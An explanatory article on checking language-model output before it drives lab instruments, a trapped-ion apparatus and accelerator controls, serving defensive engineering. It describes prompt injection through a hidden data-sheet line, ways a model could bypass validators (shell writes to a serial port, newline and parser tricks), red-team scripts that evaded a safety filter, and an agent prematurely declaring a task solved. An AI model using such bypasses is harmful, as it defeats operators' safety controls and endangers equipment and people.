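# Output validation for language models that control laboratory and industrial equipment

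## How a language model's commands reach a machine and how they can be checked

Output validation means checking a language model's output with code outside the model before anything acts on it. The practice comes from software security, where it usually protects a database, a command shell or a web browser. Language models now also send commands to laboratory instruments, robots, particle accelerators and factory controllers. A bad command to such equipment can ruin a sample or break a shaft, and no later command can undo the damage. The checking program, called the validator, passes a command, blocks it or escalates it to a person.

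AI systems controlled equipment before language models existed. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) dates the first AI system to control laboratory equipment directly, by Jan Żytkow and colleagues, to 1990. Coscientist, a 2023 system, combined language models with web and documentation search, code execution and laboratory automation to design and perform chemistry tasks. Language models widen the range of possible commands because they write text, which can contain any command the equipment accepts, as well as many it doesn't.

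### From the request to the heater

An imaginary laboratory hot plate, built from ordinary parts, has a heater, a temperature sensor and a serial port, and accepts target temperatures from 20 to 150 °C. A chemist types a request to warm the sample to 60 °C. The application puts the request into the model's prompt, along with a description of the tools the model may use. The model has no connection to the plate and can only produce text. Here it produces a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and fills in its parameters: `{"tool": "set_temperature", "celsius": 60}`.

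Many applications send such calls over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol through which a language model finds and calls external tools. A small program called an MCP server connects the application to the equipment and publishes a list of tools, with the name, description and parameters of each. The application shows the list to the model and forwards the model's calls to the server. MCP defines how calls are sent but doesn't check whether they are sensible, so the laboratory has to add a validator, normally inside the server or between the server and the equipment.

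A call that passes validation goes to the driver, the code that translates it into the device's own command language. For this hot plate, the driver writes `SET_TEMP 60` and a newline to the serial cable. The controller inside the plate stores 60 as its setpoint, or target temperature, then repeatedly reads the sensor and switches the heater on or off to keep the plate near that temperature. The heater is the actuator, the part that produces the physical effect. In a factory, the controller would be a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, motors and heaters in a repeating cycle, often many times a second. A good hot plate also has an interlock, a mechanism that prevents a dangerous state whatever the software commands. Here it is a thermal switch that cuts the heater's power at a fixed temperature.

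The validator inspects the command once, for a few milliseconds, but the controller may then hold the setpoint for hours, during which someone may put a different beaker on the plate. The validator also helps only if every command has to pass through it. A model with shell access on the same computer can bypass it by writing `SET_TEMP 150` directly to the serial port.

### What web programmers learned about untrusted text

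SQL is the language in which programs query databases. eSecurity Planet's *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* (2013) credits Jeff Forristal with the first public discussion of SQL injection, in 1998, in an article for the hacker magazine *Phrack* under a pseudonym. That article, by rain.forest.puppy (1998), in *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, works through a web page that looks up a person by phone number. The page's program glues whatever the visitor typed onto the end of a fixed query:

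`SELECT * FROM phonetable WHERE phone=5551212`

Microsoft's SQL Server 6.5 accepted several commands in a row, so a visitor who typed `5551212 select * from table1` made it run two queries. The database executed part of the visitor's data as an instruction. According to the article, Microsoft said this was not a problem.

The obvious repair was escaping, which means rewriting characters in the data so that the receiving program does not treat them as instructions. In SQL a single quote marks the end of a text value, so a program that doubles every quote in the visitor's text keeps that text inside the value. One of Microsoft's page formats already did this. Doubling quotes did not protect numeric fields such as phone numbers, because numbers in SQL have no quotes around them and an attacker can insert commands without using one. rain.forest.puppy advised checking that a numeric field contains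 only digits and, preferably, passing the visitor's values as parameters to procedures stored in the database.

That last piece of advice is the idea behind the parameterised query. The program first sends `SELECT * FROM phonetable WHERE phone = ?`, which fixes the structure of the command, and then sends the value separately. The database uses the value only to fill the placeholder, so the value cannot change the command. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security, gives the example of a visitor who enters `tom' or '1'='1` as a user name. With a parameterised query, the database looks for a user with literally that name. OWASP lists parameterised queries as the first defence and strongly discourages escaping, because escaping depends on the details of each database and OWASP cannot guarantee that it stops every injection.

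Some parts of a query, such as a table name, cannot be parameters. For these parts, OWASP recommends an allow-list, which lists the only permitted values. The code compares the visitor's input with each expected value, selects the corresponding table name written by the programmer, and raises an error if nothing matches. The error makes the check fail closed, meaning that it rejects input when it cannot determine whether to allow it. A deny-list instead lists forbidden values and allows everything else.

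The choice matters even for a plain number. *Input validation*, a page on MDN, a reference site for web developers, shows one range check in both styles and recommends the allow-list because it rejects values the programmer didn't anticipate. For the hot plate, one such value is NaN ("not a number"), which computers use for the result of calculations like zero divided by zero. Greater-than and less-than comparisons with NaN are always false. A check that rejects anything below 20 or above 150 therefore lets NaN through, while a seemingly identical check that accepts only values of at least 20 and at most 150 rejects it.

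### What the same methods do at a machine

Laboratory software often builds commands by joining pieces of text, because many instruments take their commands as lines of text. Suppose the plate has a small display and a `LABEL` command, and a model writes a label containing a newline followed by `SET_TEMP 150`. If the driver joins the label to the command unchanged, the plate receives two commands, and the second bypasses the temperature check. G-code, the line-by-line language that drives milling machines and 3D printers, has the same weakness. Many machines treat text in parentheses as a comment, so if the driver writes a job name as a comment, a closing parenthesis in the name ends the comment early and the machine executes whatever follows. In a shell string, a semicolon has the same effect. Wherever the driver inserts text, it has to escape or reject the special characters. Rejecting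 them is often the only option, since a simple instrument may have no way to represent a newline as data.

A bounded command interface is the equivalent of a parameterised query. Instead of writing free text or code, the model chooses from a fixed set of named commands with typed, range-limited parameters. If it can heat the plate only by calling `set_temperature` with a whole number from 20 to 150, the call has no free text that could hide a second command. MITRE, an American nonprofit that catalogues security weaknesses, already recommends parameter allow-lists for embedded devices, the small computers inside equipment. It links these allow-lists to the input-validation requirement of IEC 62443-4-2, a security standard for industrial components.

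A typed call prevents injection at that point, but its number can still be wrong. Databases have a similar gap. OWASP points out that even without injecting anything, an attacker can replace one legal parameter value with another that the attacker has no right to use. The remedy for databases is least privilege, which means giving each account only the permissions its task requires. Similarly, a model that only reports on an experiment could have a tool to read the plate's temperature but none to set it.

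Schema-constrained output applies the type check earlier, while the model is still writing. A schema is a machine-readable description of a permitted message's fields, their types and sometimes their allowed values. A model produces text one small piece, called a token, at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software that runs the model sets the probability of each token that would break the schema to zero, then picks from the rest. The resulting message fits the schema unless the model reaches its length limit before finishing.

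Constraining a model's output to a schema is convenient, but it doesn't guarantee a correct command. If the schema requires a `solvent` field, the model will fill it in even when nothing in the prompt says what is in the beaker. Implementations differ in whether they enforce numeric limits. The constraint is also applied where the model runs, often on another company's computers, so the laboratory's validator still has to parse each message and check that its values are in range.

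### Why the command language should be small

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, provides a theoretical basis for preferring narrow interfaces. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011), Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues argued that the set of inputs a program accepts is a language in the mathematical sense, and that nobody can secure a program in practice if its input language is hard to parse.

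Computer scientists rank languages by the machine needed to recognise them. The simplest, the regular languages, need only a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states and no other memory. Nested structures such as JSON, the format of the tool call above, also need a stack. Some inputs amount to programs in a general programming language, and no algorithm can establish their validity in every case. SQL joined this last group when it gained recursive queries. Web programmers had meanwhile been filtering SQL with regular expressions, patterns that in theory match only regular languages and were too weak even for the older SQL. Sassaman and colleagues endorse defining the small subset of SQL that an application needs and generating a parser for that subset.

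Commands made up of `SET_TEMP` followed by two or three digits form a regular language, which is among the easiest kinds of input to check. A Python script that operates the same hotplate is among the hardest. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, describes how the search engine Elasticsearch let users submit scripts in Groovy, a general-purpose language. Its developers tried to sanitise the scripts but overlooked a feature that lets a program find and call other code by name, so attackers could run whatever they liked. A laboratory that lets a model write Python for its instruments takes on the same problem.

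Momot and colleagues also reviewed 47 vulnerabilities reported between January 2015 and June 2016 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. By their estimate, better input handling would have prevented 35 of them. The other 12 mostly concerned cryptography or concurrency. Momot and colleagues advocate the method and classified the vulnerabilities themselves, but even if they overcounted somewhat, better input handling would still have prevented most of the 47.

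One fault on the list is especially relevant to validators, and it occurs when two programs read the same input differently. On Android phones, the code that verified an app's signature and the code that installed the app interpreted the package's contents differently, so attackers could install something other than what had passed verification. The same fault could affect the hot plate. Suppose the validator receives the temperature as the text `1500e-1`, which is 150 in scientific notation and within range. If the validator forwards the original text, and the plate's firmware reads digits until it meets a letter, the plate gets a setpoint of 1500. A simple fix is for the validator to discard the original text and pass the number it parsed to the driver, which writes it out afresh.

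*Taken Out of Context* (Highfill, Bratus and Patterson, 2013) proposed these methods for industrial control systems, and MITRE suggests them for software in general. Sassaman and colleagues point out that an input must be grammatical and must also cause a valid transition from the system's current state. The second requirement limits these methods at a machine, because the program may not hold all of the state. In a network protocol, the state is a set of variables inside the program, but the state of a hot plate includes what is standing on it, which the program has no variable for unless someone measures it or writes it down.

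### Three commands to one hot plate

If the model sends `"celsius": "about 80"`, the validator rejects the command because the field requires a number and the value is text. This check doesn't require any information about hot plates.

Next the model sends 1200, perhaps because it dropped the decimal point from 120.0. The message is well formed, but the validator again rejects it, because 1200 exceeds the limit of 150. This time the check requires one fact about the device, its limit, which the manufacturer can supply just once.

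The model then sends the hot plate a setpoint of 120 °C. The validator passes it because the type is right and the value is in range. If the beaker holds water, the water eventually boils, and no harm is done. If it holds carbon disulfide, a solvent that boils at 46 °C, the air around the plate will fill with vapour that can ignite on a surface at roughly 90 to 100 °C, without a spark or flame. The command is identical in both cases, so parsing it cannot reveal which liquid is in the beaker.

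The validator needs a state-aware check, which judges a command against the current condition of the equipment and materials. Lowering the fixed limit to 80 °C would keep the plate's surface below carbon disulfide's ignition temperature, but the plate could no longer boil water, and carbon disulfide would still boil. A state-aware check could instead look up the solvent in the experiment's record and apply a limit for that solvent. It would depend on the record being accurate, and could apply the wrong limit if a student swapped beakers without updating the record.

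The same three questions apply to a command for any machine:

1. Is the command well formed?
2. Is it within limits?
3. Is it safe in the present physical state?

Web security has good answers to the first, and its allow-lists also work for the second once someone has chosen the limits. It offers much less for the third. A well-built web application does check its state, but that state is in a database it can query, and a lost table may be recoverable from a backup.

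### Where OWASP draws the line

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, an entry in the 2025 edition of its list of the ten main risks for language models, defines the problem as insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of model output before it goes to other components. It advises developers to treat the model like any other user, validate what it sends to backend functions, encode output for the place where it will end up, and use parameterised queries whenever it reaches a database. MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses has a matching entry, *CWE-1426*, for products that call a generative model and fail to validate its output.

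OWASP (2026) replaced that edition on August 3, 2026, and the entry, now LLM10:2026, dropped from fifth place to tenth, although its scope grew. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the entry now covers terminals that act on control sequences hidden in model output, a problem similar to the newline in the hot plate's label. Invicti, a security vendor, interprets the lower rank as a sign that other risks became more urgent. The ranking is based three quarters on a vote among practitioners and one quarter on a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents, so it mostly reflects professional opinion.

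The current entry is narrower than its title suggests. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) summarises improper output handling as the unsafe use of output. It places wrong output under a separate entry, misinformation, and damaging actions that follow from unexpected or manipulated output under excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third. An engineer who followed only LLM10 would catch "about 80" and very likely 1200, but the 120 °C command over carbon disulfide falls under the other two entries. To address excessive agency, Respan describes a deterministic policy engine (ordinary rule-based code) that rechecks the intent and arguments of each privileged call at the moment of execution. A state-aware check belongs there, and its rules have to come from people who know the equipment.

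### Mistakes and planted text

A bad command can start as the model's own error. For example, if a procedure calls for 140 °F (60 °C), the model might drop the unit and command 140 °C. A bad command can also result from prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text for a model to treat as an instruction. For example, a supplier's data sheet might include a line in white type, addressed to AI assistants, that gives the material's required temperature as 140 °C, and a model that reads the sheet might then command that temperature.

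David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models may never have an equivalent of the parameterised query, which keeps commands and values apart in a database. A database engine can do this because it processes the two differently, but a language model receives the chemist's request and the supplier's data sheet as one stream of tokens and predicts the next token from all of it. Training and markers around untrusted text make a successful attack less likely but still possible, and an attacker can keep rephrasing to get past filters for known bad phrases. David C therefore favours deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do.

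This argument concerns the model's input. In the output, a tool call is ordinary data sent to an ordinary parser, which can separate commands from values as well as it ever could. This is the reason for checking output, and OWASP now takes the same position. In a September statement, Steve Wilson, the founder of its top-ten list, called for assuming that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled and for enforceable controls on what it can access, decide and do (OWASP, 2026).

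A command such as `set_temperature`, 140 may come from a model that dropped a unit or from one that read a doctored data sheet. The validator cannot distinguish the two cases and should give the same verdict in both. An attacker will also look for inputs that a confused model seldom produces, such as `1500e-1` or a newline inside a label. Other attacks will use sequences in which every step is permitted, such as holding a flask at 60 °C again and again until it boils dry. OWASP's *Input threats* therefore recommends cumulative limits across a chain of tool calls, with a human checkpoint before any irreversible step.

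Two further measures that David C describes suit a laboratory well. The first, from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is to reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing. After processing a stranger's data sheet, a model would be unable to heat anything until a chemist restored its permission. The second is to log refused calls and review the log. An attacker usually needs several attempts to succeed, so a run of refusals may be the first sign of an attack. It may equally mean that the model's commands no longer match the state of the experiment. In either case, someone should check the plate.

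## Checking generated experiment code on a trapped-ion apparatus

A physics laboratory can keep a model's commands almost as simple as `set_temperature`. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (Reed, Daly and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, a language model that works towards a goal by using tools repeatedly. The agent proposed settings for a magnetic resonance spectrometer at the University of Maryland. An ordinary program rejected any proposal with a missing or out-of-range setting, and the laboratory's existing control software ran the rest. The agent completed 151 experiments in 20.8 hours and took the spectrometer from an uncalibrated state to a frequency precision of about 1 Hz. But an agent that only proposes settings is limited to the kinds of measurement already in the control software.

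Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*. Their agent writes new control programs for a trapped-ion experiment at Duke University, and a validator called the safety filter checks the programs before they reach the hardware. The programs are Python scripts, which are among the hardest kinds of input to check.

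### What an experiment script controls

An ion trap uses electric fields to hold charged atoms or molecules in a vacuum, while lasers cool them, change their state and read it out. The Duke trap holds one calcium ion and one molecular ion, CaOH⁺. Its lasers and voltages must change at exact moments, so the laboratory runs them with ARTIQ, an open-source control system with nanosecond timing. *Modular Software for Real-Time Quantum Control Systems* (2022) counts more than 200 ARTIQ systems in dozens of research groups.

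*Functional Simulation of Real-Time Quantum Control Software* (Riesebos and Brown, 2022) describes the two parts of an ARTIQ experiment. Ordinary Python code runs on a laboratory computer, the host, while functions called kernels run on a dedicated controller and place events on a timeline. Each event is a command with a timestamp, and the controller carries it out when its clock reaches that time. A command might switch a digital line on or off, set a voltage, or set the frequency, amplitude and phase of a radio signal. In this trap, radio signals also control the frequency and intensity of each laser beam at the ion, through a modulator in the beam's path.

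Both the kernel and the host code can do harm. A kernel can command more radio power than a component tolerates, and the host code can do anything its user account allows, such as starting other programs.

### From a script to permission to run it

A human operator gives the agent a goal in plain language. The agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes a script and submits it as an MCP tool call. The safety filter receives every call and forwards only authorised ones to a second program, which passes them to ARTIQ. The agent can connect only to the filter, and the laboratory has disabled shells and port forwarding on that connection. This prevents the agent from bypassing the filter the way it could through a shell on the hot plate's computer.

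The filter's first step, a syntax screen, parses the script into a tree representing its calls, loops and conditions, then checks the imports and function calls against a deny-list of constructs that reach the host computer. The screen also rejects scripts that visibly branch on a measurement.

A script that passes the screen then runs in dax.sim, Riesebos and Brown's simulator, on a separate computer with no connection to the trap. The simulator replaces each device driver with a software model and records every operation the script would perform, along with its time. The filter then compares each recorded operation with the range the operator has set for that device.

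Simulating a script can catch errors that a check of its text would miss. For example, a script might start a laser's drive amplitude at zero and add 0.1 on each of eight passes through a loop, when the operator's limit is 0.5. A check of the text would find nothing wrong, because no amplitude written in the script exceeds 0.1. The simulator records the amplitude reaching 0.6 on the sixth pass, so the filter blocks the script before the trap receives anything.

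If every operation is within its range, the filter issues an authorisation token, which permits one call with exactly those contents. Running the call uses up the token, and it cannot be used for an altered script, a second submission or two simultaneous calls. The abstract of a September talk, *A Hardware-Safety-Gated System for LLM-Written native ARTIQ control code* (Xie, 2026), describes strict authorisation for every hardware operation. More precisely, each token covers a whole call, which may contain thousands of operations, and the filter has checked the simulated version of each.

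Actions that risk irreversible damage never receive an automatic token, so an operator has to issue one by hand. Wang and colleagues give the example of switching off the trap's radio-frequency field, which releases all the ions and forces the laboratory to load new ones. An upper limit on power would not catch that command, because zero is below any limit. Calls to instruments outside ARTIQ also need a human token, because dax.sim has no model of those instruments. When the simulator is unreachable or gives no definite result, the filter fails closed and escalates the call, which takes some of the operator's time. A human token can allow a set number of repeats and stays valid across sessions until someone revokes it.

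The filter writes every call and every decision to an append-only log, in which nobody can change old entries. An operator can therefore reconstruct what the agent submitted and why it ran.

### What the agent did with the trap

The agent built a set of calibration experiments in five stages. It started each stage with a short prompt, such as a request to cool the ions' motion along the trap with a particular laser, and with facts about the apparatus, including beam directions and magnetic field strength. It then wrote the code, ran it through the filter and revised it based on the results.

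The agent needed the operator's advice in only one of the five stages, sideband cooling, which removes the last units of vibrational energy from the ions. The operator told the agent to take more data per point and use a stricter test of fit, then asked for a faster sequence. The agent switched from pulsed to continuous cooling and cut the duration from about 80 milliseconds to 19. The two vibrations along the trap's axis ended with averages of 0.20 and 0.45 energy units, where zero is the lowest possible. With the ions that cold, the agent could drive the calcium ion back and forth between two states with a contrast of 0.975 out of 1. Its last experiment measured a coherence time of 904 microseconds, which is roughly how long a superposition of those two states survives.

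A harder task was to cancel the magnetic noise that 60 Hz mains power creates in the laboratory. The agent measured the noise through the ion, calculated an opposing waveform and sent it to a generator that drives a coil. QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, an account from the National Quantum Laboratory at Maryland, reports a gain of nearly a factor of ten. The ion's signal had collapsed after about 180 microseconds, and with the agent's compensation the coherence time reached 1.5 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues checked the result against a second method, leaving the noise alone and starting every measurement at the same point of the mains cycle. The coherence time was 1,497 microseconds with this method and 1,483 with the agent's waveform, a difference well within the error bars, so the waveform had evidently cancelled the mains noise.

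The agent needed repeated help with this task. It kept adjusting the waveform's overall strength and delay after the results had stopped improving, and several times declared the problem solved too early. When the researchers later put most of the same questions to the model separately, it answered them correctly. The filter could not have helped, because it passes any script that keeps every output within its range, even if the script wastes time. The simulator did not check the coil's waveforms either. The generator is outside ARTIQ, so those calls ran on tokens issued by a human.

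### How the filter fared under attack

The team tested the filter at Maryland, on a second ARTIQ apparatus built for ytterbium ions. The control hardware was live but the test used no signals from ions, so it recorded the filter's verdicts and did not directly measure damage. A language model or a researcher wrote each of 1,932 scripts, with a prediction of the filter's response. About 250 further tests targeted internal interfaces such as token handling. QLab describes the campaign as over 1,900 adversarial scripts, but 631 of them, nearly a third, were realistic calibration scripts included to check whether the filter would reject legitimate work.

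The filter approved all 631 scripts, but they were not a random sample of the laboratory's future scripts. If they had been, the result would put the rate of false rejections below about 0.5% with 95% confidence (the usual shortcut is three divided by the number of trials). All 631 used fixed sequences of operations. The syntax screen is designed to reject scripts that reset an ion according to a measurement just taken, although these are also legitimate. Wang and colleagues credit the perfect score to the filter's determinism, but determinism guarantees only that the same script gets the same verdict every time. A deterministic filter with a badly drawn rule could still reject good scripts.

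The filter performed its main task well, blocking every intended action that exceeded a configured limit, including those with values expressed in a device's internal units, set inside recorded pulse sequences or accumulated over a loop. Test attempts to reuse a token or apply it to a different call, to transfer an approval to a modified script, and to forge or erase a log entry all failed. Destructive operations on the controller remained inaccessible without an operator's token.

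The filter also approved some scripts written to get past it. Wang and colleagues sort these approvals into two groups. In the first, they hold that protection was somebody else's job, usually the operator's. The second consists of three gaps that they acknowledge as open:

- The syntax screen recognises familiar forms of misuse, but a general-purpose language offers endless ways to express the same action, and no deny-list can name them all.
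- The simulator does not reproduce every advanced function of every device driver, so its record can differ from what the hardware would do.
- A separate software tool that scans files can run a script before the filter has reviewed it.

The paper describes the filter as a gate that no execution path avoids, which is hard to reconcile with a tool that runs scripts before review. The team left this path open to keep the agent efficient and plans to close it. QLab reports that the filter blocked every unsafe or disallowed request, but this is true only because the paper counts the approvals in these two groups separately. Other scripts received no verdict because the simulator could not run them.

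*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, assessed the "tiger teams" that tried to break into computer systems. It concluded that a team could reveal flaws, but that if it failed to get in, the state of the system's security remained unknown. By that standard, the Maryland campaign was most useful for the gaps it found. The better reason to trust the numeric limits is that the check compares every operation in the record with a limit, however the script arrived at the value.

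In the test scripts, every call in the legitimate code addressed a device directly by a named method, while every script that evaded the screen used some indirect form. Wang and colleagues therefore want to replace the deny-list with an allow-list of constructs that the filter can simulate and check. The screen would still make mistakes, but it would typically reject unfamiliar code rather than admit unsafe code. It is not yet known how often it would reject legitimate code, since an agent with a more complicated task may have good reasons to write indirect code. The team plans a long unattended run to see how often such patterns arise.

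### Why the guarantee stops at measurements

The simulator contains no ion, so it needs a substitute result whenever a script takes a measurement. Riesebos and Brown let the person running a test choose these results. The safety filter always uses a count of zero photons, which means the ion is dark.

This affects a common routine that measures an ion and applies a reset pulse only if the ion is bright. In the simulation the ion is always dark, so the pulse never appears in the record and the filter never compares it with a limit. The filter's guarantee therefore covers only scripts whose operations do not depend on measurements. The agent's calibrations met that condition because each script ran a fixed sequence and stored the counts for later analysis. The agent could still react to a result by writing another script, which the filter also checked.

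Simulating both outcomes of every measurement can take too long to be practical, because each yes-or-no measurement can double the number of paths through the script. A script with n measurements can have up to 2ⁿ paths. For 20 measurements that is 1,048,576 paths, or about 12 days at one second per simulation. Real experiments make far more measurements. The calibration scans that Riesebos and Brown used to time their simulator had 20 points with 100 repetitions each, or 2,000 measurements if each repetition takes one. If the operations depended on every result, there could be around 10⁶⁰² paths.

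Loops make checking harder. A script that repeats a step until the ion turns bright may stop after one pass or after a thousand, so it has no fixed number of paths, and no method can determine for every such script whether it will stop. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016), which covers methods for analysing all of a program's paths, uses the term "path explosion" for this growth in the number of paths. It warns that the usual shortcut of checking only a limited number of passes can miss important paths. Engineers who verify PLC programs face the same problem.

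The figure 2ⁿ is a worst case, though. Suppose each of 20 measurements decides only whether to fire the same reset pulse, and the pulse affects nothing later in the script. A checker can then examine both outcomes of each measurement and merge the two paths before the next, which takes 40 checks in total. If the script raises a laser's power by one step after every bright result, the final power depends only on the number of bright results, which has 21 possible values. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) lists merging paths and summarising loops among the partial remedies. These techniques need a checker that can handle many values at once, but the filter runs a script once with one set of values. Wang and colleagues leave the problem to future work.

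Another approach is to check each value when the script uses it. *HERA* (Gomez, Bittner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Stanford and SLAC, a US national laboratory, that writes its own code to measure graphene devices at very low temperatures. Before the agent starts, the operator runs code that loads the device's limits into the instrument software. The software then raises an error before applying any setting outside those limits, whichever path the script has taken. This avoids path explosion because a script follows only one path when it runs. However, the limits are poorly isolated from the agent, which has shell access to the computer that controls the instruments, so the protection depends partly on the agent not changing them. The Duke agent can reach its filter only through tool calls.

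Enforcing limits at run time would complement simulation at Duke, but the checks would have to be fast. An ARTIQ kernel must place each event on the timeline before the event is due, and each additional check in the kernel would leave less time to do so.

### What the operator has to keep right

The filter enforces whatever limits the operator writes, so if the operator types 5.0 instead of 0.5, it will approve an amplitude of 4. The operator must also enter limits that apply to several devices together, such as the total optical power when several channels feed one beam. Reed and colleagues set each limit at a level the hardware can sustain, below its absolute maximum, which leaves some room for mistakes.

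The filter checks only the outputs that the current script commands. Wang and colleagues argue that a value left over from an earlier script needs no second check, because the filter or an operator already approved it. But two values that are acceptable separately can be unsafe together. Suppose one script leaves a channel running at 60% of the power that a shared component can take, and the next script turns on a second channel at 60%. Each script is within its limits when checked alone, but the component receives 120%. Simulation in dax.sim does not supply the missing state either, because a signal that the current script has not set has an unknown value. Reed and colleagues avoid this problem for required settings by rejecting any proposal that omits one, so none of those settings can carry over unnoticed.

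Wang and colleagues give two incompatible accounts of what the filter does when a script uses a device that the operator never declared. In the design description, the filter blocks the call and escalates it to a person. In the test report and the table that lists the boundary of the filter's protection, a channel outside the configuration is out of scope and passes. The second account is safer to assume because it comes from the part of the paper that reports how the running system behaved. The filter would then treat devices as a deny-list does, leaving a forgotten device unprotected, whereas an allow-list would make it unavailable. The filter's source code is public, and a laboratory that adopts it can check which account is correct by submitting a script that addresses a harmless undeclared channel.

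When a script passes, the filter stores a fingerprint of its text and does not simulate an identical script again. If the operator later tightens a limit, the old approval remains valid, so a script that breaks the new limit can run. The operator has to cancel such approvals by hand, because the filter does not detect the change or identify the approvals it affects. Wang and colleagues considered repeating every simulation after each change too demanding during routine tuning. But the record of a script's operations does not depend on the limits, so the filter might be able to store that record and check it against the new limits without running the simulator again. An approval also has to cover the values that a script reads when it runs. The agent's later experiments took the laser frequency from a shared dataset, where the value can change while the script's text stays the same.

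The operator also relies on the simulator, which Riesebos and Brown designed for testing a laboratory's own software. They report an average timing accuracy of 97.9%, measured by comparing the simulated length of an experiment's timeline with its length on the real controller. That figure doesn't measure whether the simulated voltages and powers are right. They also list differences in how the simulator and the controller treat the same script. The simulator accepts some Python that ARTIQ's compiler would refuse, and it interprets certain nested blocks of simultaneous operations differently. It also cannot reliably predict when a kernel will fall behind its own timeline, which raises an error on the real controller. If that error ends a script between switching a laser on and switching it off, the laser could stay on, even though the simulated run ended safely. The token can prove that the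 simulator and the controller were given the same script, but not that they read it the same way, which was also the problem with the Android packages that one program verified and another installed.

### Equipment the agent could not use

Wang and colleagues barred the agent from using two especially hazardous devices. One is a valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber, where the oxygen reacts with a calcium ion in the first step of making the molecular ion. The valve and its high-voltage line are in the simulator's record, but the configuration marks them as denied, so any script that operates them fails.

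The other is the oven that supplies atoms to the trap. It runs from a bench power supply on a serial cable, outside ARTIQ, so the simulator would never record its commands. The agent has no tool for controlling it, which is the simplest form of least privilege. This protection requires no limits, simulation or judgement about individual commands. But it only works if the agent's code cannot reach the computer at the other end of the cable, so the gaps that could let a script act on a host computer matter here too.

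### Whether a narrow guarantee is worth more

Wang and colleagues deliberately limited the filter to one guarantee, that no script drives a declared device past its declared limit. They argue that this narrowness keeps the guarantee verifiable and auditable. The argument has merit. No language model is involved in the decision, so planted text that misleads the agent cannot also mislead the filter. When the filter blocks a script, an operator can look up the operation and the limit it broke, and anyone who repeats the check with the same inputs should get the same answer. A filter that tried to judge whether an experiment was sensible would need a model of the physics or another language model, and its decisions would be much harder to verify.

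But the guarantee holds only if the script goes through the filter, its operations don't depend on measurements, the stored approvals are current, and the simulator reproduces what the hardware will do. An auditor can confirm the comparison between a recorded value and a limit, but the recorded value comes from a simulator whose behaviour Wang and colleagues call only approximately correct for now. They also claim that more expressive code never enlarges the set of unsafe actions the agent can reach. Their own tests contradict this, because the scripts that got past the syntax screen did so by being more expressive. The argument for a narrow guarantee is convincing for the comparison step but overstated for the system as a whole.

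The team published the conditions and named who is responsible for most of them, which is useful because a laboratory can then work through the list. The paper calls an approval correct by design in the cases it assigns to the operator, but that label does not make damage less likely if the operator forgets.

Some hazards would remain even if every condition held. During HERA's first safety check on one graphene device, the leakage current through a gate (an electrode that controls the device) began to rise faster than the voltage, though the voltage was still within the permitted limits. The agent stopped and requested help. The operator ruled the leakage acceptable 11.4 hours later and let the agent continue. A simulator that models the instruments but not the device under test would have recorded only permitted voltages and missed the rise in leakage.

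## Channel lists and limits at particle accelerators and X-ray beamlines

A synchrotron light source is a particle accelerator that keeps electrons circling in a ring and uses the X-rays they give off. The X-rays leave the ring through beamlines, each with its own optics, sample stage and detectors. The Advanced Light Source (ALS) in Berkeley, California, has more than 40 beamlines. An interruption of its electron beam typically stops dozens of experiments at once for at least half an hour, and sometimes for several hours, according to Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility*. Language models now operate parts of the ALS and of the Advanced Photon Source (APS) near Chicago. A single command at these facilities is usually much simpler than a Duke script because it consists of a name and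 a value, but there can be millions of names to choose from.

### Process variables

Both facilities run on EPICS, the Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System, which represents a machine as a large collection of process variables, also called channels. *Channel Access* (Kasemir, 2014), a set of slides from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, defines a process variable as a named piece of data with attributes. For example, `SR03C:COR:H1:CURRENT` could hold the current in a corrector, a small magnet that nudges the beam sideways, and its attributes would include the unit, amperes. A program reads the variable by sending its name over the network, and writes to it by sending the name and a new value. The input/output controller, a computer attached to the equipment, receives the new value and drives the magnet.

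A language model's command to a control channel is almost always well formed, so parsing catches very few errors. For example, one wrong digit in the channel name produces a valid command to a different magnet.

The ALS has more than 230,000 process variables. The agent there looks up the exact name for a phrase such as "beam size" in a database of about 10,000 important ones. The database makes a wrong name less likely, but the facility still needs a separate list of the channels that the agent may write to.

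### One write, step by step

The ALS agent runs on Osprey, a framework for connecting language models to safety-critical equipment. Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc introduced it in *Osprey* (2025). Osprey's *Architecture Overview* describes how the current version handles one request. An operator asks the agent to raise the horizontal corrector in sector 3 by 0.5 A. A second agent looks up the channel name. The main agent reads the present value, 1.2 A, adds 0.5 and calls a tool named `channel_write` with the value 1.7.

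Three checks run before the call reaches the control system. The first is a master switch, which blocks all writes unless the facility has turned them on. The second looks up the channel's minimum, maximum and largest permitted step in a database of limits, along with whether the agent may write to the channel. In the configuration shown in Osprey's *Add a Connector*, this check rejects any channel missing from the database, so the database is also an allow-list. The third check shows the operator the channel and value, then waits for approval. The connector, the code that communicates with EPICS, then checks the limits again and sends the write.

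*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is the main account of Osprey's use at the APS. The APS gate also checks whether the requester is authorized to take the action.

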